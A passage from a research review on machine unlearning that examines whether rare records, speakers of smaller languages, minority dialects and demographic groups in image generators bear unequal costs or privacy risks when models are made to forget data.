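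Testing rare facts also takes more care with wording. Maharjan and Liu asked models about lesser-known entertainers, first by name and then by description. None of the models had undergone unlearning, yet dropping the name lowered GPT-5.4's score by 21 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 17. An unlearned model could recall an obscure fact under one phrasing and fail to under another, and a test with a single phrasing would show only one of these results.

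The missing experiment would be easy to run with invented data. Krishnan and colleagues showed the model some invented people ten times as often as others, so they would only need to compare how unlearning affects the frequent and infrequent people it wasn't meant to remove. Researchers could also use Behemoth, which lets them set how often each fact appears, although Iofinova and Alistarh have so far given every fact the same frequency.

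## Are rare facts and minority records harder or easier to erase?

The harms described so far mostly affect what a model should keep, but unlearning can also erase some data less fully than other data. If two people ask a company to delete their records, and the model keeps a clear trace of one and almost none of the other, the company has honoured one request less well. Utility metrics can't reveal this because they don't measure forgetting. SalUn, for example, forgot some image classes less fully than others, but those classes differed in how many images people had withdrawn, not in how rare they were.

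Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether rare data fare worse. Wei, Li and colleagues found that rare records leak more after unlearning (*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2025), while Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts are easier to erase.

### How to measure what is left of a record

Wei and colleagues used three membership inference attacks to guess whether a record had been in the training data. The simplest uses the model's loss on the record, since models usually predict text better if they were trained on it. Another divides the loss by the record's compressed size, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict. The third, Min-K%, uses only the 20% of words or word pieces to which the model gave the lowest probability, because unseen text tends to contain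 more very improbable words.

To score an attack, researchers give it a record from the forget set and one that was never in training, and count how often it ranks the first as the likelier member. This frequency is the AUC (area under the curve). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. PrivLeak, a measure from the MUSE benchmark, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC on unlearned model − AUC on retrained model) / AUC on retrained model

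A score of zero means the attack can't distinguish the two models. In Wei and colleagues' usage, a positive score means the model still holds some of the record, and a negative score means over-forgetting. Over-forgetting also leaks information, because an attacker can reverse the rule and treat an unusually high loss as the sign of a deleted record. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of −0.9 means an AUC of 0.05, and the reversed attack is right 95% of the time.

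### The same emails with a rarer area code

Wei and colleagues used emails from Enron, in which the Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times and 484, for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. In the GPT-2 experiments, they trained the model on 10,000 emails and then unlearned 100 of them, using three different sets of 100. The "random" set was emails containing phone numbers. The "canary" set was the same emails with every area code changed to 484. The "minority" set was real emails with the rarest area codes. The random and canary sets differ only in area code, so any difference in leakage between them must come from the code.

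They did the same with email domains and the year of judgment in European human-rights cases, using six unlearning approaches on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B. In most combinations, PrivLeak was at least 20% larger in magnitude for the rare records. For the phone numbers, this held in 38 of 42 comparisons with GPT-2 and 30 of 42 with Llama-2.

"Minority" here means any under-represented value, according to a footnote in the paper. Nobody sorted the emails by the sender's ethnicity, gender or language, so the result applies to demographic minorities only if their records are unusual in a similar way.

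The 20% figure also ignores the sign of the score. These are some of the results for the loss attack:

| Model and data | Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, phone numbers | No unlearning | +0.190 | +0.283 | +0.340 |
| | SCRUB | +0.167 | +0.251 | +0.321 |
| | Gradient ascent | +0.089 | +0.140 | +0.127 |
| Llama-2, phone numbers | No unlearning | +0.060 | +0.242 | +0.172 |
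| | SCRUB | +0.059 | +0.162 | +0.170 |
| | Gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| Llama-2, court cases | No unlearning | +0.056 | +0.094 | +0.076 |
| | SCRUB | +0.056 | +0.094 | +0.073 |
| | Gradient ascent | −0.046 | −0.376 | −0.624 |

Gradient ascent made Llama-2 over-forget everything, most of all the ordinary emails in the phone-number data and the rare cases in the court data. The court result rightly counts as higher leakage for minorities, even though the method removed too much of those records. Most of the other negative scores also come from Llama-2, with random labels or NegGrad+, a version of gradient difference.

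### A gap that existed before unlearning

The rows without unlearning show that rare records leaked more from the start, and the AUC figures behind the scores help explain why. Before unlearning, the loss attack on GPT-2 did about equally well on the ordinary emails (0.533) and the canaries (0.531). On the retrained model, it scored 0.448 on the emails and 0.414 on the canaries. The difference therefore comes from the retrained model, which gives the code 484 a low probability because the code was very rare in its training data. Training on the canaries raised that probability, so they had changed the model more than the ordinary emails had, and an unlearning method had more to undo.

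Gradient ascent closed 53% of the AUC gap between the original and the retrained GPT-2 for the ordinary emails, 50% for the canaries and 63% for the minority emails. By that measure, it erased the canaries about as well as the ordinary emails, and the minority emails better. SCRUB changed the model so little that its scores mostly reflect the original model.

PrivLeak also exaggerates some of the differences because it divides by the retrained model's AUC. For email domains, that AUC was 0.426 on the random set but only 0.165 on the minority set. Before unlearning, PrivLeak was 278% higher for the minority emails, while the plain difference in AUC was only 47% higher (0.189 against 0.129). The exaggeration is smaller for the canaries. On the phone numbers, their excess is 49% by PrivLeak and 38% by the plain difference in AUC.

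A subtler problem is that all 100 canaries carry the same code, so 484 makes up a noticeable share of the phone numbers in training and is then absent from the retain set. The model could learn from the canaries collectively that 484 is a common code. A real person with a rare code would not appear alongside many others who share it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this, because inserting other canaries into the training data changed how strongly a model memorised a canary whose own number of appearances stayed fixed.

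Wei and colleagues used a single random seed, and their attacks were weak. On canaries that nobody had tried to unlearn, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.531, which is barely better than guessing. A PrivLeak of 0.283 is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but the records aren't necessarily safe, because stronger attacks exist.

Their preferred method, Langevin unlearning, adds random noise to the weight updates during both the original training and unlearning. On the phone-number canaries it scored 0.144, about half the score of the original model trained without noise. But the model trained with noise already scored 0.152 before any unlearning, so nearly all the protection came from the original training. A company that trained its model without noise can't add that protection when a deletion request arrives.

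### Common facts that survived

Krishnan and colleagues measured whether a model could still state a fact. They put half of their 10,000 invented people in a retain group and split the rest into three roughly equal groups. Two were to be forgotten, one after frequent exposure and the other after ordinary exposure, and the third was left untouched to measure side damage. The frequent group's biographies appeared ten times as often, with varied wording. The team trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million parameters on the biographies, then used questions and answers to unlearn one attribute, such as the employer.

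In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. When the model had to complete a sentence from a biography instead, it kept about 20% more accuracy for the frequently seen people than for the rarely seen ones. For people not targeted for erasure, accuracy fell by only 10% on biographies, compared with the 25% drop on questions described earlier, so the procedure damaged question-answering more than the underlying knowledge. The frequency effect held at every model size, and larger models kept more of the biographies. With refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know", biography accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, so this method hid the facts without erasing them.

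The team then tried real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred near each other:

| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 |

In every experiment, the model forgot the rare group more thoroughly for the same loss of utility. Even where it stopped naming a common fact, it kept at least 99% of its original score when asked whether the right answer was true or false.

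The facts labelled rare here are not very rare. The low-count group includes the fact that Shakespeare wrote *Othello*, and even in the least frequent book facts used, the title and author had appeared together 101 times. A private person's address might appear only once. The OLMo results are therefore weak evidence about the records that deletion requests usually concern, although the invented biographies are closer to such records.

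Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion with a different method. They add small random changes to a model's weights and measure the relative change in each text's log-probability. Texts whose log-probability barely changes count as hard to unlearn. Frequent texts and those closely connected to others tend to be hard, while unusual ones tend to be easy. This fits the earlier argument that memorised content sits in sharply curved directions, but the method assumes that unlearning disturbs the same texts as random noise does.

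Frequency and connection to other facts may have different effects. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models recalled well-connected facts better before unlearning (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the correlation turned negative (−0.14 to −0.25) in all eight combinations of subject and model. The paper's explanation is that connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so each step of ascent weakens them again. With a different unlearning method, the correlation stayed positive.

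### Further to fall, and faster to fall

An experiment on images by Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found both patterns at once. They ranked the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by Feldman's memorisation score, took the 3,000 most memorised, the 3,000 least memorised and 3,000 from the middle, and unlearned each set separately. They scored each result by multiplying three terms, one for the forget set, one for the retain set and one for test images:

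score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, so a perfect match scores 1.

With most methods, the most memorised images gave the worst scores. Yet accuracy on those images was the easiest to reduce, while accuracy on the least memorised ones was hard to reduce and keep low. These findings are compatible because the scores measure how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one, which is a different target from low accuracy. A retrained model still recognises a typical photograph of a horse, so the original model needs no change to match it. The retrained model fails on most of the highly memorised images, so matching it on those requires a large change.

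The scores for SalUn and random labelling showed the reverse pattern. Training on wrong labels works well for memorised images that a retrained model would get wrong anyway, but it makes the model forget too much about typical ones. Which records are disadvantaged therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning gets harder when the forget set is entangled with the retain set, that is, when the model represents the two similarly. Their measure divides the spread within each set by the distance between the sets' centres. All three memorisation groups had fairly high entanglement, so even the unusual examples that the model had memorised did not stand clearly apart from the rest. That experiment kept the model fixed and varied the data. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion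 by varying the model while keeping the data and algorithm fixed.

Unlearning the groups separately worked better than unlearning them together. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned a mixture of 1,000 images from each group in CIFAR-10 all at once, by training further on the retain set, the score was 0.85. Unlearning one group at a time, from least to most memorised, raised the score to 0.94. Leaving the least memorised group alone and choosing a suitable method for each of the others raised it to 0.97. Splitting the mixture at random into three parts gave only 0.71, so the gain didn't come from smaller batches.

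### An attack tailored to each record

Wei and colleagues' attacks apply one rule to every record, so they confuse unusual text with text that the model hasn't seen. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built an attack that avoids this. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran 40 unlearning requests on each, for 10,240 unlearned models per method. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to the outputs of models that had learned and then unlearned it, and another to the outputs of models that had never seen it. The attack then assigns a new model's output on that image to whichever curve makes it more likely.

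The tailored attack on SCRUB and L1-sparse had two to three times the ordinary attack's advantage over guessing. The ordinary attack was right less than 55% of the time, which on its own looks like nearly complete forgetting. Every method left some forgotten images more exposed than they were before unlearning.

Unlearning could also weaken protection for people who had not asked for their data to be deleted. The attack's confidence rose for over half of the retained images with SCRUB and L1-sparse, and for nearly 70% with NegGrad+. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because further training on the retain set makes the model overfit it. An attacker with access to the model both before and after unlearning may learn still more. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) exposed retained records better with a measure that combines the two models than with the confidence of either one alone.

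Hayes and colleagues did not sort the images by rarity, so their results show that unlearning protects some images less than others, but not whether rare ones fare worse. Their test on Google's PaLM 2 comes closer to answering that question. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions together with 100 random strings, 100 invented personal details and 100 false answers, and then unlearned one kind at a time. When they continued training on the remaining data, the random strings were best hidden after two passes, but then the model over-forgot them, and by the tenth pass they were as detectable as at the start. The model forgot the personal details and false answers slowly, and the attack stayed above 80% accuracy on them throughout, so no single stopping point suited all three kinds.

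Stopping unlearning separately for each record didn't solve the problem. In another test, Hayes and colleagues dropped each random string from the unlearning batches once its probability had fallen to the level expected of an unseen string. Many strings kept losing probability anyway, probably because unlearning the others lowered the probability the model gave to random strings in general. The attack was still right over 75% of the time.

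Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, support choosing vulnerable records deliberately, because tests on random samples underestimated the leakage. They used a form of gradient ascent to unlearn chosen sequences of seven word pieces from a language model. Their attack identified up to 54% of these sequences while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones. PrivLeak combines what an outsider can infer from the unlearned model alone with how far that model differs from a retrained one, but they treat the two separately.

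### Can both findings be right?

Krishnan and colleagues asked whether a model could still produce a fact, while Wei and colleagues asked whether the model differed from one that never had the record. Suppose training raises the log-probability of an ordinary record by 1 and of a rare one by 3, and unlearning removes 50% of the first increase and 70% of the second. The rare record was proportionally easier to erase, but its log-probability is still 0.9 higher than before training, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary record. The model may no longer be able to state the rare fact, but an attacker can still detect that it once could.

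The two studies also mean different things by "rare". A canary is a record with an unusual value, while Krishnan and colleagues' rare facts are ordinary facts with fewer repetitions. If somebody withdraws one web page that mentions the capital of France, a model retrained without it will still know the capital, so unlearning the page means deleting almost nothing. But if success means that the model can no longer recall the capital, the fact is nearly impossible to erase. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) separates facts learned from one Wikipedia article into two kinds. A retrained model gets the facts unique to that article wrong, but it can infer others from related articles, and these should survive deletion.

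Part of the disagreement may come from when the models learned the material. Wei and colleagues added their records by fine-tuning an already trained model, while OLMo learned its facts during its original training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), models that answer questions about pictures lost fine-tuned knowledge much faster during unlearning than knowledge from their original training.

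The reconciliation fits the evidence on gradient ascent in GPT-2, but is not established for other methods or larger models. Llama-2's results on the court cases suggest that rare records face a different risk, which is that unlearning erases them so fast that it overshoots.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to settle this question would vary repetition and unusual content independently. Each invented record would appear once, ten times or a hundred times, and would contain either a common value or a rare one. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses part of this design. It repeats 100 ordinary stories 128 times each, and separately repeats 100 stories with random text attached. To avoid the problem with area code 484, each rare value should belong to only one record. The experiment should also control when records appear in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, moving eight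 appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure, a logarithmic measure of memorisation, from 3.26 to 6.80.

Researchers would train many small models, each on a different random half of the records, as in Hayes and colleagues' experiment, so that every record has its own baseline. After unlearning, they would test recall with several phrasings and run the tailored attack on the same records. For each record, they would report the gap between the original model and the retrained model, the signed gap between the unlearned model and the retrained model, and the ratio of the two. They would also have to compare unlearning methods at equal utility.

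If the ratio is larger for rare records, rarity itself makes erasure harder, and the remedy is a better unlearning method. If the ratio is the same but rare records start with a larger gap, the problem is how much the model memorised during its original training, and noise or other limits on memorisation would help more. If the gap is negative for rare records, gentler unlearning would be needed.

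Testing whether this affects minority groups would also require records with demographic labels. The invented people in Orsingher and colleagues' benchmark have these labels in balanced numbers, and the benchmark already includes a membership inference attack. For real facts, *LMEnt* (2025) links what a language model knows to how often each fact appeared in its training data, including facts that appeared ten times or fewer. Facts this rare are far closer to a private person's record than anything in the OLMo test.

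## Do speakers of smaller languages and minority dialects bear more of the cost?

Language is a convenient way to group people when testing a language model, because researchers can translate the same questions and compare the scores. Unlearning could harm speakers of a small language in two ways. The model's performance might drop more in their language than in English, or a fact that a company deleted in English might stay available in their language.

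### Unlearning in ten languages at once

The best evidence on the first kind of loss comes from an early study with small models. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, took two sizes each of XGLM and BLOOM, two older families of multilingual models, and made them unlearn 32 sentences in ten languages. They used gradient difference, with a small retain set in the same languages. Then they tested the models on 1,012 other sentences, again in all ten languages. These are some of the results for the larger XGLM model, with 2.9 billion parameters:

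| Language | Training text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,324 GB | 69 | 923 | 13 | 38.5% → 36.2% |
| Chinese | 485 GB | 192 | 2,574 | 13 | 37.5% → 33.0% |
| French | 304 GB | 36 | 185 | 5 | 43.7% → 41.3% |
| Arabic | 64 GB | 93 | 404 | 4 | 36.2% → 33.2% |
| Urdu | 7.8 GB | 132 | 15,339 | 117 | 33.9% → 28.5% |
| Telugu | 5.3 GB | 64 | 10,443 | 162 | 37.1% → 30.9% |
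| Swahili | 3.2 GB | 129 | 1,082 | 8 | 33.1% → 29.7% |
| Basque | 0.35 GB | 72 | 873 | 12 | 38.1% → 34.0% |

Unlearning removed 10–17% of next-word accuracy in the four low-resource languages, compared with 6% in English. In all four models, average perplexity also rose by a larger factor in the low-resource languages than in English, though the factors were only 1.2 and 1.0 for the smallest BLOOM model. A model retrained without 32 sentences would hardly differ from the original, so the unlearning method caused nearly all of this damage.

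The amount of training text doesn't explain the whole pattern. Basque had the least text by far, yet its perplexity rose by about the same factor as English's. Perplexity rose far more in Urdu and Telugu, which have both little training text and a non-Latin script. Basque and Swahili share a script with English and may have benefited from what the model retained of English, but two languages of each kind are too few to tell.

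Choi and colleagues' own method, LingTea, changes the retain loss. It trains the new model to match the original model's predictions on texts where the original is confident, and to learn more from the text itself where the original is unsure. With LingTea, the larger XGLM model's perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.5 in English and 1.7 in the low-resource languages. But next-word accuracy in the low-resource languages fell by 5 points, as much as with the cruder method.

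A second experiment, on facts such as Paris being the capital of France, gave mixed results. In the larger BLOOM model, accuracy on retained facts fell by 5.8 points in English and by an average of 1.2 points in Catalan, Hindi and Bengali. In the larger XGLM model, it rose slightly in English and fell by 1.8 points in the other three. This experiment included none of the four smallest languages.

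### Unlearning only in English

Most unlearning research uses only English data. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested how unlearning in English affects other languages. They translated the TOFU questions about 200 invented authors and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on them in ten languages. Then they used gradient difference in English to make the model unlearn two of the authors.

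In the table, resource class rates how much text and other data a language has, with 5 the highest. The third column shows how much the probability of the right answer changed for questions about retained authors. The last column shows how much the probability of the forgotten answers fell, as a percentage of the fall under retraining.

| Language | Resource class | Change on retained facts | Forgetting, compared with retraining |
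|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | −0.24 | 110% |
| French | 5 | −0.10 | 84% |
| Indonesian | 3 | −0.09 | 77% |
| Korean | 4 | −0.08 | 76% |
| Russian | 4 | −0.09 | 55% |
| Japanese | 5 | −0.09 | 44% |
| Hebrew | 3 | −0.07 | 38% |
| Arabic | 5 | −0.07 | 35% |
| Farsi | 4 | −0.07 | 32% |
| Hindi | 3 | −0.05 | 18% |

The retrained model's probabilities for retained facts were within 0.01 of the original model's in every language, so the unlearning method caused the losses in the third column. English lost the most by far. Among the other nine languages, the less-resourced ones lost slightly less. When Farashah and colleagues unlearned in each of the other languages instead, the loss in that language ranged from 0.13 for French to 0.25 for Indonesian, again with no clear trend by resource class.

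When NPO was applied in English, no language lost more than 0.02. But NPO also removed less, and the English answers it was meant to remove still had a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.09 after retraining.

Farashah and colleagues' figures for ordinary web text don't support a general rule that unlearning in lower-resource languages disrupts the model more, although the researchers conclude that it does and cite Farsi as an example. Unlearning in a class 5 language raised perplexity by 0.98 on average across all ten languages, compared with 1.02 for class 4 and 0.98 for class 3.

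None of the ten languages is as small as Basque or Wolof. The training data also covered the invented authors equally well in every language, whereas most real facts appear far less often in a small language than in English. The experiment therefore leaves out much of the disadvantage that small languages have.

### Answers in the wrong language

After unlearning, a model can keep its facts but answer in a language the user doesn't understand. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) taught Qwen2-7B the details of 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then made it unlearn some of those people using forget and retain sets in English only. Afterwards, the model answered almost every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in.

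On facts the model was meant to keep, ROUGE and other scores based on wording dropped to zero or nearly zero in every language but Chinese. When Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the meaning instead, 90–94% of the answers were correct. Neither kind of score describes the loss well. The answers to Korean questions were 94% correct by meaning, but a Korean speaker who can't read Chinese would have understood almost nothing in them.

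Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent on English answers lowers the probability of English words, and that a strongly multilingual model can do this by switching to words with the same meaning in another language. Llama 3.1 switched to Spanish when asked in English, while Llama 2, which is much less multilingual, hardly switched. English, German and Russian speakers were affected as badly as Korean speakers, so the harm did not depend on the size of the language.

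### Does unlearning in every language do more damage?

Using forget and retain sets in all five languages almost eliminated the switching in Qwen2. However, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning in every language increases damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in several languages.

They trained three models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on invented facts in three different sets of six languages, which gave nine trained models. They then unlearned some of the facts in one, three or six of the languages, stopping each run at about the same degree of forgetting in the languages used. The averages were:

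| Languages used for unlearning | Forgotten answers still given in full | Gibberish in answers to forget questions | Drop in probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

The share of gibberish rose more than fivefold, but only in answers to questions about the forgotten facts. A user would prefer "I don't know" to gibberish, but gibberish in those answers isn't damage to unrelated abilities. Unlearning in six languages damaged retained facts no more than unlearning in English alone, but more than unlearning in the best three languages. The evidence for extra damage therefore depends on the baseline.

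The last column is also an average over six languages. One of the sets included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, and before unlearning, the models could answer most questions about the invented facts in all three languages. A breakdown by language would therefore have been informative, but Skow and colleagues published only the average.

For many other small languages, existing models are too weak for such a test. On a multiple-choice reading test where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 25% and 27% in Somali, Igbo, Yoruba and Shona before any unlearning. Its accuracy in those languages could hardly fall further, as with Kannada in the compression research.

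### How far forgetting spreads

The second kind of loss is weaker privacy protection. If a Hindi speaker asks a company to delete personal facts and the company unlearns them only in English, people who know that person may still find those facts by asking in Hindi. In Farashah and colleagues' experiment, unlearning in English achieved 84% of the required forgetting in French but only 18% in Hindi.

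The same table suggests that languages with more side damage also get more protection. Across the nine languages other than English, the loss on retained facts and the fall in the probability of forgotten answers have a correlation of about 0.8. Hindi had the least damage and the least protection, and French had the most of both. An English-only update seems to affect some languages more than others, both in what the model should forget and in what it should keep. Low side damage in a language distant from English may therefore mean that the deletion hardly worked there.

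Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, chose languages that help to separate the influence of script from that of language family. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts in one language and then unlearned them either in English or in the original language, by training the model to say that it didn't know. The scores show how often it still gave the right answer in the original language:

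| Language of the facts | Shares English's script | Shares English's family | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | Yes | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | Yes | No | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | No | Yes | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | No | No | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads best between languages that share both a script and a family. In these four cases, script appears to matter more than family. Turkish, which is unrelated to English, benefited at least as much as German, while Russian benefited little. Skow and colleagues found something similar within Hindi, where unlearning facts using questions in one script carried over poorly to the same questions in another.

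Script is also only part of the explanation. Korean shares neither script nor family with English, but Farashah and colleagues' English-only unlearning worked better in Korean than in Russian. They found that similarity in sentence structure best predicted how far forgetting spread, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for only 12–16% of the variation.

The effect of a language's resource level is less clear. Hindi and Indonesian are in the same resource class, yet forgetting reached 18% of its target in one and 77% in the other. *μ²-Bench* (2026), which measures how much scores drop in languages left out of unlearning, also shows no consistent pattern. On one of its two scores, all four methods caused larger drops in high-resource languages in one configuration and in low-resource languages in another.

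Skow and colleagues cover far more languages than anyone else, testing 174 language-script combinations, 101 of them low-resource. They counted forgetting in another language as adequate if it reached at least 90% of what retraining would achieve. Gradient difference met this standard in 71% of the other languages, SimNPO in 30% and RMU in 18%. Gradient difference did best partly because, on average, it forgot more than it should have.

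Most of the languages where forgetting worked worst were low-resource, but so are most of the languages in the benchmark. Large languages were also among the worst, and with RMU, Russian was the worst case for 27 of 70 unlearned models. The comparison leaves out languages in which a model had never properly learned the facts. Llama-3.2-3B could state the facts adequately in only 30% of the languages tested, so its poor knowledge of many small languages protected people's privacy in those languages.

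A company that can't translate every request could choose its languages more carefully. Among the six languages in the low-resource set, the worst choice of three left about twice as much of the material meant to be forgotten in the other three as the best choice. Skow and colleagues' selection method, COVER, favours languages whose internal representations in the model closely match those of the languages left out. It left 8–27% less of that material than the average choice. On real news articles with human translations, including Swahili and Bengali, the reduction was only 3–6% for passages from the beginning of a document and smaller for passages from the middle.

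*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) points out that models should forget some knowledge in every language and some only in one language context. For personal data, though, it is hard to see why a deletion request should apply only to English.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

No published study appears to test whether unlearning toxic text makes a model worse at African American English or at text that mentions minority identities. The nearest evidence comes from work on detoxification, which makes a model less likely to produce offensive text.

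Xu and colleagues tested several detoxification methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) and found that they made models worse on both African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They trace the problem to the data used to identify toxic text. The people who label it often don't know African American English and mistake harmless sentences for offensive ones. Many comments that really are toxic also target minorities, so words for those groups become associated with toxicity. A method that learns from these labels suppresses the dialect and the identity terms along with the abuse.

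In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues compared detoxified and ordinary models on tweets in African American English and in "white-aligned" English, the variety associated with white Americans. Detoxification harmed the models' ability to predict African American English more than their ability to predict white-aligned English. It lowered toxicity scores in both varieties, but the scores remained substantially higher for prompts in African American English. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers also found that automatic classifiers were more likely to label tweets in that dialect toxic.

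The dialect labels in this research are estimates. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for instance, used a statistical model that was trained on 60 million tweets and inferred dialect from where people were tweeting. The results are therefore about a style of writing and only indirectly about the people who use it.

A later paper, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), raises the possibility that safety training can also help speakers of minority dialects. When given prompts in African American English, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers that scored 11% higher for ease of reading than the standard version's. The paper suggests that the standard model's safeguards had limited how much it simplified answers for speakers of the dialect. But this comparison used only prompts in that dialect, so the uncensored model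 may write more simply for everyone.

Detoxification differs from unlearning, which limits how far these results carry over. Only one of the four methods Xu and colleagues describe trains the language model further, and it uses harmless text instead of pushing the model away from a forget set. The other three use a separate model of toxicity to steer or filter the language model's output. Xu and colleagues also have no retrained model for comparison.

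The problem with the labels could carry over to unlearning, however. Unlearning toxic text requires deciding which text is toxic, and a forget set chosen with biased labels would contain too much harmless African American English. According to the gradient account, unlearning that set would also make the model worse at the rest of the dialect. Adding plenty of harmless African American English to the retain set should reduce the damage, but nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

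## Does erasing a concept from an image generator change who appears in its pictures?

The prompt "a person walking down a street" doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, but the picture an image generator produces usually suggests both. Erasing an unrelated concept from the model, such as clocks or a company's logo, could change who appears in its pictures, and the usual checks would miss it.

### How concept erasure works

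Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Concept erasure changes the model so that it no longer generates a particular concept, such as a celebrity, an artist's style or nudity. The forget set is therefore a concept rather than a list of training pictures.

One of the simplest methods is UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. It edits the matrices that connect words to the picture. Let c be the list of numbers that represents a phrase, c* the list for a harmless replacement, and W₀ the original matrix. UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

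Σ ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² (concepts to erase) + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² (concepts to preserve)

The edited model then responds to "Kelly McKernan", a living artist, much as the original model responded to "art". A formula produces the edit without any training. The second sum works like a retain loss, but it directly protects only the listed concepts.

The usual checks on concept erasure don't measure who appears in the pictures. Researchers test whether a classifier still finds the erased concept, whether the model can still draw other randomly chosen concepts, and whether image quality has held up. They mostly measure quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of a reference set (lower is better). For example, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced a method called ESD, used a nudity detector, FID and a score for how well each picture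 matches its prompt.

### Bias scores in EMMA

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) added such a check to a benchmark of 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of harmful content. It tested UCE, ESD, MACE, CA and FMN. MACE edits weights and adds small trained modules, CA trains the model to treat a concept like a broader one ("cat" like "animal"), and FMN weakens the link between the concept's words and the picture. FMN ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others on version 1.4.

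For gender, they wrote 15 prompts in three versions, such as three people, three women or three men "sitting on a bench together", and generated ten pictures from each. The score is

bias = average of [similarity(neutral, men) − similarity(neutral, women)]

A positive score means the pictures from neutral prompts look more like the pictures of men. For ethnicity, they used ten prompts and compared white people with Black people and with Asian people in the same way. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They calculated bias for only 45 of the 206 concepts.

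The table shows each method's change in bias from its original model, in thousandths. Each figure is an average over the five kinds of concept, with the lowest and highest of the five in brackets. Plus signs mean more bias towards men or white people.

| Method | Men over women | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original score, version 1.4* | 5 | 31 | 21 |
| CA | +1.6 (−5 to +7) | +3.2 (+1 to +8) | +4.2 (+1 to +7) |
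| ESD | +6.2 (+2 to +9) | −5.6 (−7 to −3) | −2.0 (−6 to 0) |
| UCE | +0.6 (−3 to +4) | +2.6 (−2 to +8) | +4.2 (−3 to +14) |
| MACE | +3.0 (−1 to +5) | +1.6 (−5 to +6) | +1.8 (−1 to +7) |
| *Original score, version 2.1* | 9 | 52 | 67 |
| FMN | −8.8 (−11 to −7) | −19.6 (−25 to −17) | −27.8 (−30 to −25) |

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that erasure increases bias towards men and white people to varying degrees. For the four methods on version 1.4, gender bias rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and ethnic bias in 24 of 40. FID, a measure of image quality, improved in 16 of the 20 combinations of method and kind of concept, so image quality was a poor indicator of increased bias. They also write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but its ethnic bias was equal to or lower than the original model's for every kind of concept.

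The shifts are very small. If the neutral pictures originally had a similarity of 0.800 to the pictures of men and 0.795 to those of women, ESD's average shift would widen that gap from 0.005 to about 0.011. This more than doubles the score, but only because the score started near zero. The paper gives no margins of error, so a second set of random pictures might reverse the direction of many of the shifts.

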